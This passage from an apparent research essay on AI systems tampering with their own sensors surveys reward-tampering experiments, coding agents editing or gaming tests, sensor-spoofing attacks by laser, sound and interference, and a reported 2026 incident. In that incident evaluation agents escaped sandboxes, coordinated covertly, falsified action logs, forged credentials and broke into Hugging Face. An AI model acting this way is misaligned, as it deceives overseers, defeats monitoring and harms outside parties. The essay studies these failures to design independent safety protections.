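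Official practice has long accepted low-bandwidth covert channels. The Orange Book, the first systematic US criteria for evaluating secure computers, advises that a covert channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings and that one above 100 bits per second is high. It also recommends that, where possible, a system be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. A later guide to covert channels in the same series, *The Rainbow Books*, distinguishes noisy channels from noiseless ones. Noise slows a sender down, but the sender can repeat each bit until it gets through.

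These figures make sense for secrets because the harm grows with the number of bits leaked. Copying a one-megabyte file takes about three months at 1 bit per second and less than a day at 100 bits per second, so a slow enough channel may not be worth an attacker's time.

A safety alarm's output may be a single bit, so even an AI limited to changing one bit a day can silence the alarm on the day the vessel overheats. Millen's preference for worrying about repeated channels therefore doesn't carry over to sensors, where one well-timed change may be enough. A limit for a sensor has to restrict how far the AI can move the reading or how long it can delay the alarm at any moment, as well as how much information it can send over time.

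## Experiments with learning agents that can reach their own sensors

Proofs about kernels cover everything a program could do to a monitor, whatever its aims, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained agent will use an open route to its own sensor. In most of the experiments so far, the sensor delivers the agent's score, so the agent has a strong incentive to interfere with it.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

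Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Simulations usually pass the reward straight to the learning program, so nothing the agent does in the simulated world can alter it on the way. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that protection by storing each reward as the distance between two blocks in the agent's 3D world.

The platform delivers a reward of 3 by placing the second block 3 units from the first block's original position. The learning program then reads the actual distance between the blocks. If the agent pushes the second block, it corrupts only one reading, because the platform repositions that block for the next reward, but pushing the first block corrupts every later reading. The true reward is the measured quantity T, the distance is the reading M, and pushing a block is a bypass path.

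In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on this platform to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counts as tampering if the reward sent and the reward read ever differ by more than 10.

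| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner, penalised by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner that receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

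The standard learner moved the blocks to new positions and left the apples alone. The last row's learner received rewards that did not depend on the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them, yet it still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. This rate is the baseline for judging the other agents.

The figures average only two training runs per agent. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard learners, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs.

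### Asking about one action while taking another

The approval agents learn from a supervisor who scores each action for its overall consequences, including later ones. They choose the action with the best score at each step and don't plan ahead. This removed their reason to walk over to a block to tamper with it. But when gathering apples brought them next to a block, they picked it up because that raised the next reading.

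Decoupled approval deals with this remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for gathering apples and 0 for pushing a block, and a push adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary approval agent gets feedback on the action it takes, so it receives 1 for gathering and 10 for pushing, and learns to push. A decoupled agent that currently takes each action half the time gets different results. Its feedback on gathering is 1 or 11, depending on which action it took, for an average of 6. Its feedback on pushing is 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Gathering therefore scores 1 higher on average, the same difference as in the supervisor's original scores.

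For policy gradients, a method that adjusts the policy's parameters directly, the proof takes one line. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true approval and c the corruption. Let g(k) be the change in the parameters that would make k more likely. The expected update in any situation is

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so no change can make every action more likely. The corruption term is therefore zero, and on average the agent learns as if nobody could touch the blocks.

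The agent's actions can still affect the blocks throughout. Decoupling breaks only the link between an action and the feedback on that same action. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupling as a special case of path-specific objectives in which the default action comes from the agent's own policy.

In the experiment, decoupling cut tampering from 18 to 6 per cent for policy gradients, the same rate as for the agent with nothing to gain, and from 26 to 12 per cent for Q-learning. The Q-learning agent makes more queries about actions it already rates highly, so it has to scale down the updates for frequent queries. Without that correction, tampering was 19 per cent with the same feedback, and Uesato and colleagues describe a case in which the uncorrected algorithm converges on tampering. A causal influence diagram that shows only the agent's objective would not distinguish the two versions.

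The proof assumes that a corruption shifts the score by the same amount whatever the agent asks about. This assumption fails for an action that specifically raises the feedback on itself, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling can work without it, as it seems to have done in their simulation.

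The experiments also depend on accurate approval from the supervisor. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. People could not give feedback that many times, and they may find it hard to judge an action that the agent never carried out.

*MONA* (2025) tests a related method on a sensor, a simulated camera that watches an agent push boxes into a hole. An ordinary learner blocked the camera. The method combines a short planning horizon with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead, and the resulting agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that a short horizon alone isn't enough, since the agent may still tamper if tampering is rewarded immediately. The approval agents did so when they were close enough to block the camera.

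When approval was very noisy, the agent in *MONA* was worse at avoiding tampering than when it received no approval at all. But without approval it needed a longer planning horizon to learn the task, and longer horizons make multi-step tampering worthwhile.

### A detector that the agent learned to avoid

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the probability of tampering. They subtracted a penalty proportional to that estimate from the agent's reward, and ended the episode if the estimate exceeded one half.

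In an initial test on a standard learner that had never trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. A new agent that did train against it eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of episodes it did so without the detector ending the episode. The initial test did not predict this because the standard learner had no reason to avoid detection.

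The same detector did cut accidental disturbance from 6 to 2 per cent for the learner that received its rewards directly. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detectors with training that removes the incentive. Another option is to use the detector only after training, to decide whether to deploy the agent.

### Path-specific objectives in two simulations

In the first of Farquhar and colleagues' two experiments, the agent has only three actions, and its task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can use it only by pushing the person into the river. The designers treat the person's position as the delicate part of the world, and a separate tally, hidden from the agent, deducts 11 points for a push.

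| Agent | Points earned | Points after deducting for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The standard agent pushes the person aside. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as if the person would stay where they are, finds it blocked, and takes the long route.

The last row is the most relevant to sensors. Dividing the difference of 0.53 points by the 11-point deduction gives about one push in every 20 runs. All of these pushes are accidents, but once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short way and collects its 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it's more worrying for a safety sensor. By the same logic, an AI that had accidentally disabled an alarm would then plan to take advantage of its absence, because the method only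 removes the AI's incentive to disable the alarm.

The second experiment simulates a service that recommends articles to ten types of user. Users who like what they see return more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they are shown. A system can therefore raise its score by making its users more predictable. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the systems to influence users' loyalty to the service. They scored the systems with preferences held at their default, which they tried estimating by simulation, by a simple rule and by freezing.

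Across 100 repetitions of the simulation, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Simulating random recommendations worked marginally better than the other two. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, so the method affected only preferences, the variable it was meant to protect.

But the drift continued, because an accurate system repeatedly shows people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in them whether or not the system gains from it. Even a system that recommended at random caused some drift.

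An earlier method, which moved the systems between groups of users, at first reduced preference drift because it slowed learning. Later it made the systems more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting further.

### Disagreement between sensors as evidence

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, study cases where several sensors measure the same outcome and nobody can check it directly. They built four datasets, each with a trusted part, where all the measurements are correct, and a larger untrusted part, where the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was a failure. A detector has to tell real successes from faked ones without access to the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

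One dataset contains short programs about a diamond in a vault. A robber may take the diamond, and three measurements check the shine, hardness and description of the vault's contents. If the robber leaves behind a rock as hard as a diamond, it passes only the hardness check. The training data include 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10 per cent of the untrusted examples are fakes that pass all three checks.

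The most interesting detector learns from partial failures. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, at least one of them is probably wrong. A model that has learned to recognise the circumstances of such disagreements may also recognise cases where tampering made all three measurements wrong. Redundant sensors can therefore be useful even when one action can disturb them all, provided that some attempts at tampering partly fail and leave the measurements in disagreement.

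The results were mixed. This detector did best on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, but still did much worse than a model trained on the true answers. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to the model trained on the true answers. On a set of programs with tests, none of the new methods improved much on the baselines. Roger and colleagues point out that in two of the four sets, including this one, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence.

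The researchers built the tampering into fixed data, so none of it came from an agent trying to evade the detector. The benchmark therefore leaves out the pressure that defeated the detector in the block experiment. More recent experiments use language-model agents that choose whether to exploit their tests.

### Coding agents and the tests that score them

When a language model writes software, tests act as its sensor. The measured quantity is whether the program meets the instructions, and the reading is whether the tests pass. The specification should forbid routes that make the tests pass without a correct program.

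In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat when they can read and edit the tests used to grade them. They altered tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, which also forbade editing the tests, and gave them up to ten attempts. An agent could pass only by cheating, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

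When the researchers changed a single expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9 per cent of short programming problems. When they added a test that contradicted an existing one, it cheated on 54 per cent of the software project tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Several changes to the conditions had large effects, all measured on tasks with contradictory tests.

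| Change in conditions | Agent and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback | Average of all models, software projects | 33% | 38% |

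Stricter instructions and the option to stop reduced cheating while leaving every route to the tests open, so access alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. But the effects varied by task and model. Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems and made little difference on software projects, and the option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the two OpenAI models. These measures also don't remove an incentive in the formal sense, because the models had finished training and neither measure changed what that training had rewarded.

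Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only, which stopped agents from editing them. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by making edits. Agents could still write programs that passed the tests without following the instructions. In those cases they influenced the test results through the program itself, which tests must respond to in order to be useful.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero. The test results still depend on the program, but the agent can't see what the program would have to match. As with the sensor that combined the AI's action with a coin toss, an agent's control over a reading depends on what it can observe as well as what it can affect. The agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks when the tests were hidden.

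The researchers then asked other language models to spot the cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on software projects, where the agents cheated most.

Locking the tests works better when the only concern is interference with the tests. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) has agents run machine-learning experiments in a workspace containing the program that evaluates them. Attempts to tamper with the evaluator were common, and locking it eliminated them with limited overhead. The benchmark counts leaks of test data into training separately, because they raise the score in a different way. Locking has no clear equivalent when a model grades its own work, an arrangement that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes as increasingly common in training.

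*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares models trained with and without write access to their tests. In models with access, changing how the training signal responded to signs of a shortcut substantially reduced cheating and restored performance on honest coding tasks.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried four remedies on a model with 7 billion parameters, and each brought the cheating rate below 20 per cent. A larger penalty for detected cheating also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training set, from 38 to 15 per cent on one benchmark and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. Removing examples of cheating from the data used before reinforcement learning kept the rate near zero throughout. But all four remedies need some access to the true reward, or to information about whether the model cheated. In the heater plant, that would require a second, trustworthy measurement of the vessel, and engineers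 who had one could connect the alarm to it instead.

### Paths that the designers chose

In each of these experiments, the designers decided in advance how the agent could reach its sensor. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because when the blocks were too far away, the agent didn't explore enough to discover that moving them earned reward. The 78 per cent tampering rate therefore depends partly on where the designers put the blocks, and a rate near zero could just mean that the agent had not found them yet.

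*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models playing text games with a planted flaw. The models often needed several games to discover the flaw, but once they had exploited it, they almost always did so again. A short trial could end before a model discovers the flaw and therefore record no tampering.

Planting the flaws makes cheating easy to measure but limits what the experiment can find. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), for example, trains models against a set of tests with exactly three known weaknesses. This design can show whether training leads a model to use a weakness and how this varies with the model's size, but not how many weaknesses an ordinary set of tests contains. The impossible tasks can't be passed honestly, so cheating rates on them don't estimate how often the same models cheat on ordinary work.

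Kumar and colleagues describe their platform as a "valid but incomplete unit test". Engineers should distrust any method that fails on it, but one that passes may still fail in the real world, where there are more ways to tamper. Kumar and colleagues also note that agents could complete their tasks without touching the blocks. An AI that runs a plant shares its surroundings with its sensors, so it is more likely to come across a bypass path in its normal work.

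The experiments also depend on knowledge that a plant's engineers lack. Experimenters can check which reward the simulator sent, and the designers of the impossible tasks know that every pass is a violation. Even so, behaviour can be hard to classify. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback device working. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about coding agents, which sometimes have legitimate compatibility reasons to change how tests run. Repairing or recalibrating a probe raises the same problem.

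Designers can also overlook a path in an environment they built themselves. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, reports that in an earlier version of a task, an agent ran its own code on the machine that graded it. The agent did this by exploiting a flaw in the environment, an action the designers had not listed as possible.

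## Unmodelled channels in deployed systems and how safety engineers bound them

Channels that no design diagram shows have also been found outside benchmarks. Some ran through the air or a power cable, and one let hundreds of AI agents work together when they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Nuclear and chemical engineers have long planned for unexpected channels, and their methods for protecting safety sensors do not require proof that a controller has no influence on those sensors.

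### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady rate. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, connected ten transistors through programmable switches. It tested each design on real hardware and scored it on output strength and how close the frequency came to 25,000 cycles per second. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target.

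Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. Tracks on the circuit board, meant only to connect components, acted as the aerial. A verifier who checked the wiring diagram would have found no path from the PCs to the output.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory's equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply. The researchers simulated a typical successful oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one, but the simulated circuit did not oscillate.

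Bird and Layzell conclude that simulations cannot produce such novel sensors, because the programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit. A world model has the same limitation. Their experiment shows that a search that only optimises a score, with no information about radio, can find a channel its designers left out. But the researchers had deliberately dropped the constraints that make ordinary electronics predictable, so the result doesn't indicate how often a conventional design has such a channel. The surroundings also influenced the circuit, whereas the ban is on an AI influencing a sensor.

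### Sensors that respond to the wrong kind of signal

Commercial sensors also respond to things they are not meant to measure. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers often respond to light as if it were sound. The researchers used a laser to give commands to voice assistants from up to 110 metres away, and at similar distances through closed windows. A microphone's specification describes its response to sound, so an engineer who relied on it would have no reason to include an arrow from light to the microphone's output in a causal diagram.

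Sound can disturb motion sensors. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues studied accelerometers with tiny moving parts. Sound near a part's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor reports movement that isn't happening. Earlier work had used sound to disable gyroscopes. According to Sugawara and colleagues, the accelerometer attack went further and precisely controlled the sensor's output.

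The case closest to the heater plant is in *Trick or Heat?* (2019), which used electromagnetic interference to shift the output of temperature sensors. An attacker could manipulate a temperature control system, or keep its alarm from sounding, without touching the equipment. In tests, an infant incubator and other real systems acted on the false readings. The interference has the same effect as the fan, but it acts on the sensor's electronics instead of cooling its tip.

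Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify these effects by how energy is converted between seven kinds of signal: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of conversions leads from an outside signal to an unintended electrical output. In the microphone, for example, light produces heat, heat produces movement, and movement produces a voltage. Each chain is a directed path, so a modeller can use the list to look for missing arrows. The list gives the possible kinds of arrow but not their strengths, which engineers have to measure for each sensor.

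A small error in a reading can also cause a large error in the system that uses it. Suppose interference adds 0.01 degrees per second to a gyroscope's reading, and a navigation system calculates the vehicle's heading by adding up the turns. After an hour, the heading is wrong by 36 degrees. A limit on influence therefore has to cover both the sensor's output and the quantity that the alarm or controller uses. Xiao and colleagues note that feedback can make the problem worse, because a stabiliser that corrects for false movement can cause real shaking.

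In these demonstrations, people aimed suitable equipment at a chosen sensor. Xiao and colleagues cite studies that question how practical such attacks are outside the laboratory. An AI that runs a plant may have no laser or transmitter, although its pumps and switches produce sound and electromagnetic fields. The demonstrations show that the couplings exist, but not that an AI could exploit them with ordinary plant equipment.

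*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a world model's confident but wrong prediction that makes an unsafe action appear certified. Omitting a coupling from the model can produce such a prediction.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records.

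Each agent worked in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. The design assumed that the agents could reach neither the public internet nor one another, but both separations failed because of a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The service was partly a safeguard, since it spared the sandboxes from contacting public sites directly. The designers therefore knew that each agent could reach the service and permitted it, but they missed that the agents could use it to reach the internet and one another.

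About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The evaluation's scorer worked like a sensor. The measured quantity T was whether an agent had exploited a particular weakness in a piece of software, and the reading M was the agent's score. To pass, the agent had to submit a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the software.

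But the agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by another route, in effect enforcing a ban on bypass paths. They called such a scorer "causal". METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The scorer did not check how flags were obtained, and METR believes the flags alone would have been enough.

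Rules about causal paths are difficult to enforce because a monitor needs evidence of the path the AI took, and that evidence comes from another sensor, in this case the record of the agents' actions. The agents worked hard to falsify this record. METR found clear signs of altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. All the alterations it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

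OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Anyone relying on such logs as safety evidence needs to know which account is right.

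OpenAI's investigation found that agents had already used the same service to communicate in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity on 26 May. Responders linked an alert on 27 June to a similar evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. In early July, after agents had taken control of the service and overloaded it, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to pass messages through the service, which blocking the known routes had not ruled out.

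One incident refutes the claim that these sandboxes isolated the agents, but it doesn't give a failure rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but dividing 700 by that number would be misleading because the agents recruited one another. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, so their behaviour was closer to a single event than to 533 independent trials.

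METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The evaluation also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Since the channels were in software, the incident is only indirect evidence about physical sensors.

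OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that operators must keep testing whether those controls still work.

### Independence between control and protection

Safety engineers have applied the same principle to physical plants for decades. Three standards set out much of the practice. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as chemicals, and IEEE 603 covers safety systems in nuclear power stations.

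IEC 61511 distinguishes the control system that runs a process from the safety system that stops it when something goes wrong. In the heater plant, the AI belongs to the control system, while the alarm and anything that cuts the heater's power belong to the safety system. The two systems must be separate enough that the control system cannot compromise the safety system. If one faulty sensor could both cause a dangerous control action and disable the protection against it, the two systems may not share that sensor unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

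IEEE 603 has a similar rule for single events. If one credible event can both make a control system create a dangerous condition and disable the channels meant to protect against it, the designers must provide other equipment that the event cannot disable. If engineers treat the AI's choice to run the heater and the fan together as such an event, the plant needs a second way to detect a hot vessel, one that the fan cannot affect.

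These rules allow the control system to influence a safety sensor's reading. When a reactor's control system moves the control rods, the safety system's neutron detectors must respond, or they would be useless. Independence here means that a fault in the control system does not stop the safety system from acting, so the requirement is closer to a limit on bypass paths than to the exact ban on causal influence.

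Engineers use several measures to achieve this independence. The following table applies them to a vessel with two instruments.

| Measure | Example | Shared cause it addresses | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Put the instruments on opposite sides of the vessel | One draught or fire reaches both | The temperature of the room |
| Separate power | Run one instrument on a battery | A voltage dip disturbs both | A shared battery charger |
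| Diverse design | Pair the temperature probe with a pressure gauge | Identical instruments have the same design fault | The same technician calibrates both |
| Common-cause analysis | Trace every cable, program and maintenance task | A dependence that the designers overlooked | Causes that nobody thinks of |

Xiao and colleagues note that different types of inertial sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not affect another. They suggest putting several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer. But they also point out that redundant sensors do not protect against electrical interference that travels along shared wiring, because it can reach all of them.

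The way a system combines its readings can also undo the benefit of having several sensors. Suppose two accurate probes measure a vessel at 25 degrees, and the fan then lowers one reading to 20. An alarm with a threshold of 24 stays silent if it averages the readings, because the average is 22.5. An alarm that sounds when either reading reaches 24 still works, although it will raise more false alarms. Xiao and colleagues describe a driving system that combines satellite positioning, laser ranging and inertial sensing. When the other two sources are uncertain, the satellite signal dominates, and an attacker who falsifies it can control the combined estimate.

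### The beta-factor calculation

Engineers use the beta factor to estimate how much shared causes weaken redundancy. The factor, β, is the fraction of a sensor's failures that affect all the redundant sensors at once. If each of two sensors fails with probability q when needed, its failures divide into a shared part, βq, and a separate part, (1 − β)q. The probability that both fail is then approximately

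P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If q = 0.001 and no failures are shared (β = 0), the result is 0.001² = 0.000001, or one in a million. If 5 per cent of failures are shared (β = 0.05), the shared part is 0.00005 and the separate part is 0.00095. The total is then 0.00005 + 0.00095² ≈ 0.000051, or roughly one in 20,000, which is about fifty times worse than full independence.

| Share of failures in common, β | Probability that both sensors fail | Compared with full independence |
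|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 11 times |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 51 times |
| 10% | 0.000101 | 101 times |
| 100% | 0.001 | 1,000 times |

Even when β is only 5 per cent, shared causes account for about 98 per cent of the double failures. Adding a third sensor with the same weaknesses reduces the probability that all three fail by less than 2 per cent, because the shared cause disables the third sensor too. If the sensors failed independently, a third would reduce that probability a thousandfold. Engineers therefore gain more by making the sensors less alike than by adding more of the same kind.

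Double failures are rare, so few plants can estimate β from their own records. IEC 61508 includes a checklist that scores a design on matters such as separation, diversity and staff training. For sensors, the score gives a β between about 1 and 10 per cent. The checklist turns engineering judgement into a consistent number, but it relies on the causes of failure resembling those it was designed to cover.

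### A controller that can reach both sensors

An AI that can disturb both sensors is a common cause that failure statistics do not cover. Engineers can estimate from past records how often wear, weather and mistakes cause equipment to fail. But how often an AI disturbs the sensors depends on its policy, and records from plants with conventional controllers contain no such cases.

The timing of false readings matters as well as their frequency. Suppose each of two probes has a fan beside it, and the AI runs both fans only when it overheats the vessel, which happens on one day in 1,000. Each probe then gives a false reading with probability 0.001, the same figure as in the beta-factor calculation, but both probes fail every time the vessel is too hot. Ordinary faults seldom coincide so exactly with overheating. An optimised policy may make them coincide because a false reading benefits the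 AI most when a true one would set off the alarm.

To include the AI in the calculation, let a be the probability that it disables both sensors when the vessel is too hot. The probability of a double failure becomes

a + (1 − a) × 0.000051.

If a is 0.01, the total is also about 0.01, nearly 200 times the figure without the AI. Nobody has a sound basis for choosing a value for a. In the experiment with movable blocks, tampering rates varied widely depending on how the agents learned. An update to the AI could suddenly change the value of a without any change to the sensors.

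Routine sensor tests don't rule out influence by the AI either. Technicians normally simulate the dangerous condition and check whether the alarm sounds. If the AI isn't running during the test, or has nothing to gain from using the fans at that point, the sensors will pass.

Engineers can instead ask which combinations of the AI's actions would disable all the protection. Fault-tree analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, lists the smallest combinations of faults that cause a system to fail. Suppose a vessel has a probe and a pressure gauge. The fan can distort the probe's reading, a valve can distort the gauge's reading, and a voltage dip in the mains supply can disable both instruments. The smallest combinations that defeat both are the voltage dip alone and the fan together with the valve.

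Once the gauge runs on a battery, a voltage dip alone no longer disables both sensors. The remaining combinations that do are the fan with the valve and the dip with the valve. If these were independent random faults, each with probability 0.001, each combination would occur about once in a million demands, and engineers might accept the risk. But an AI that controls the fan and the valve can use both whenever it chooses, so multiplying the probabilities makes no sense. Taking the valve away from the AI removes both combinations, because each one requires it.

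The resulting requirement is that no combination of actions available to the AI may disable every instrument that protects against a given danger. The AI may heat the vessel and even disturb one instrument, provided that another still triggers the alarm. Both this requirement and the exact ban rely on a complete list of what the AI can affect. If the list omits a channel to any sensor, that channel violates the ban, but it defeats this protection only if it reaches every instrument or if the AI can combine it with a way to disable the rest.

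The Hugging Face incident is a reason to analyse weaknesses, credentials and permissions in combination. OpenAI reports that agents can combine them into routes that engineers may not notice when they assess each one separately. It also recommends using AI systems to search for such routes before someone else does, though routes may still exist even if the search finds none.

### Sensors that reveal tampering

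Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue for tamper-revealing hardware in *Provably Safe Systems*. They say that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. A sensor that erases its secret key when disturbed, like the one described earlier, could also use the key to sign each reading. The AI might still be able to damage the sensor, but it could not do so unnoticed.

Such a sensor would expose many of the attacks that a verifier cannot rule out in advance, including some that nobody has described, as long as they involve opening the casing or forging a message. But like the authenticated sensor link discussed earlier, a signature shows only where a reading came from, not whether the reading matches the vessel's temperature.

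| Event | Does the signature check catch it? | Does the casing detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replays old readings | Yes, if each reading includes the time | No |
| Someone opens the casing | Yes, once the key is gone | Yes |
| Someone copies the key and forges readings | No | Only if copying disturbs the device |
| A fan blows on the probe | No | No |
| Interference shifts the voltage before signing | No | No |

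The last two rows matter most for an AI that shares its surroundings with the sensor. A sensor cannot be sealed off completely because some physical signal has to reach it, such as heat for a probe or sound for a microphone. In Sugawara and colleagues' experiments, light entered through the microphone's own opening, so they did not have to break a seal.

A designer can extend the idea by making the sensor detect such interference. *Trick or Heat?* proposes a low-cost detector for electromagnetic interference at the frequencies that affect a temperature sensor. Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy circuit that is as vulnerable to interference as the real sensor but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. If the dummy's output changes, something other than that quantity is acting on the circuit. In the heater plant, an airflow meter beside the probe would serve a similar purpose.

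These additions make more kinds of tampering visible, but each detects only the kind of disturbance its designer anticipated. Proving that the sensor reveals every disturbance would require the same complete list of physical couplings as proving the exact ban. Xiao and colleagues also warn that shields and filters can weaken the response to the signal the sensor is supposed to measure.

The key also has to stay secret. During the events around the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained a signing key from the shared package service and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted. This shows that a valid signature is no longer useful evidence once the AI can use the key. The case doesn't refute a proposal for specially built hardware, because this key was in ordinary software.

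Detecting tampering protects people only if something acts on the warning. For the vessel, the safety system can cut the heater's power whenever a signature fails or an interference detector responds. An AI rewarded for heating would then lose reward by disturbing the sensor, and a false alarm would only cause some lost production. The AI must be unable to affect the circuit that cuts the power, or it could disable that circuit instead. Any backup controller that takes over from the AI must be able to operate without the suspect sensor.
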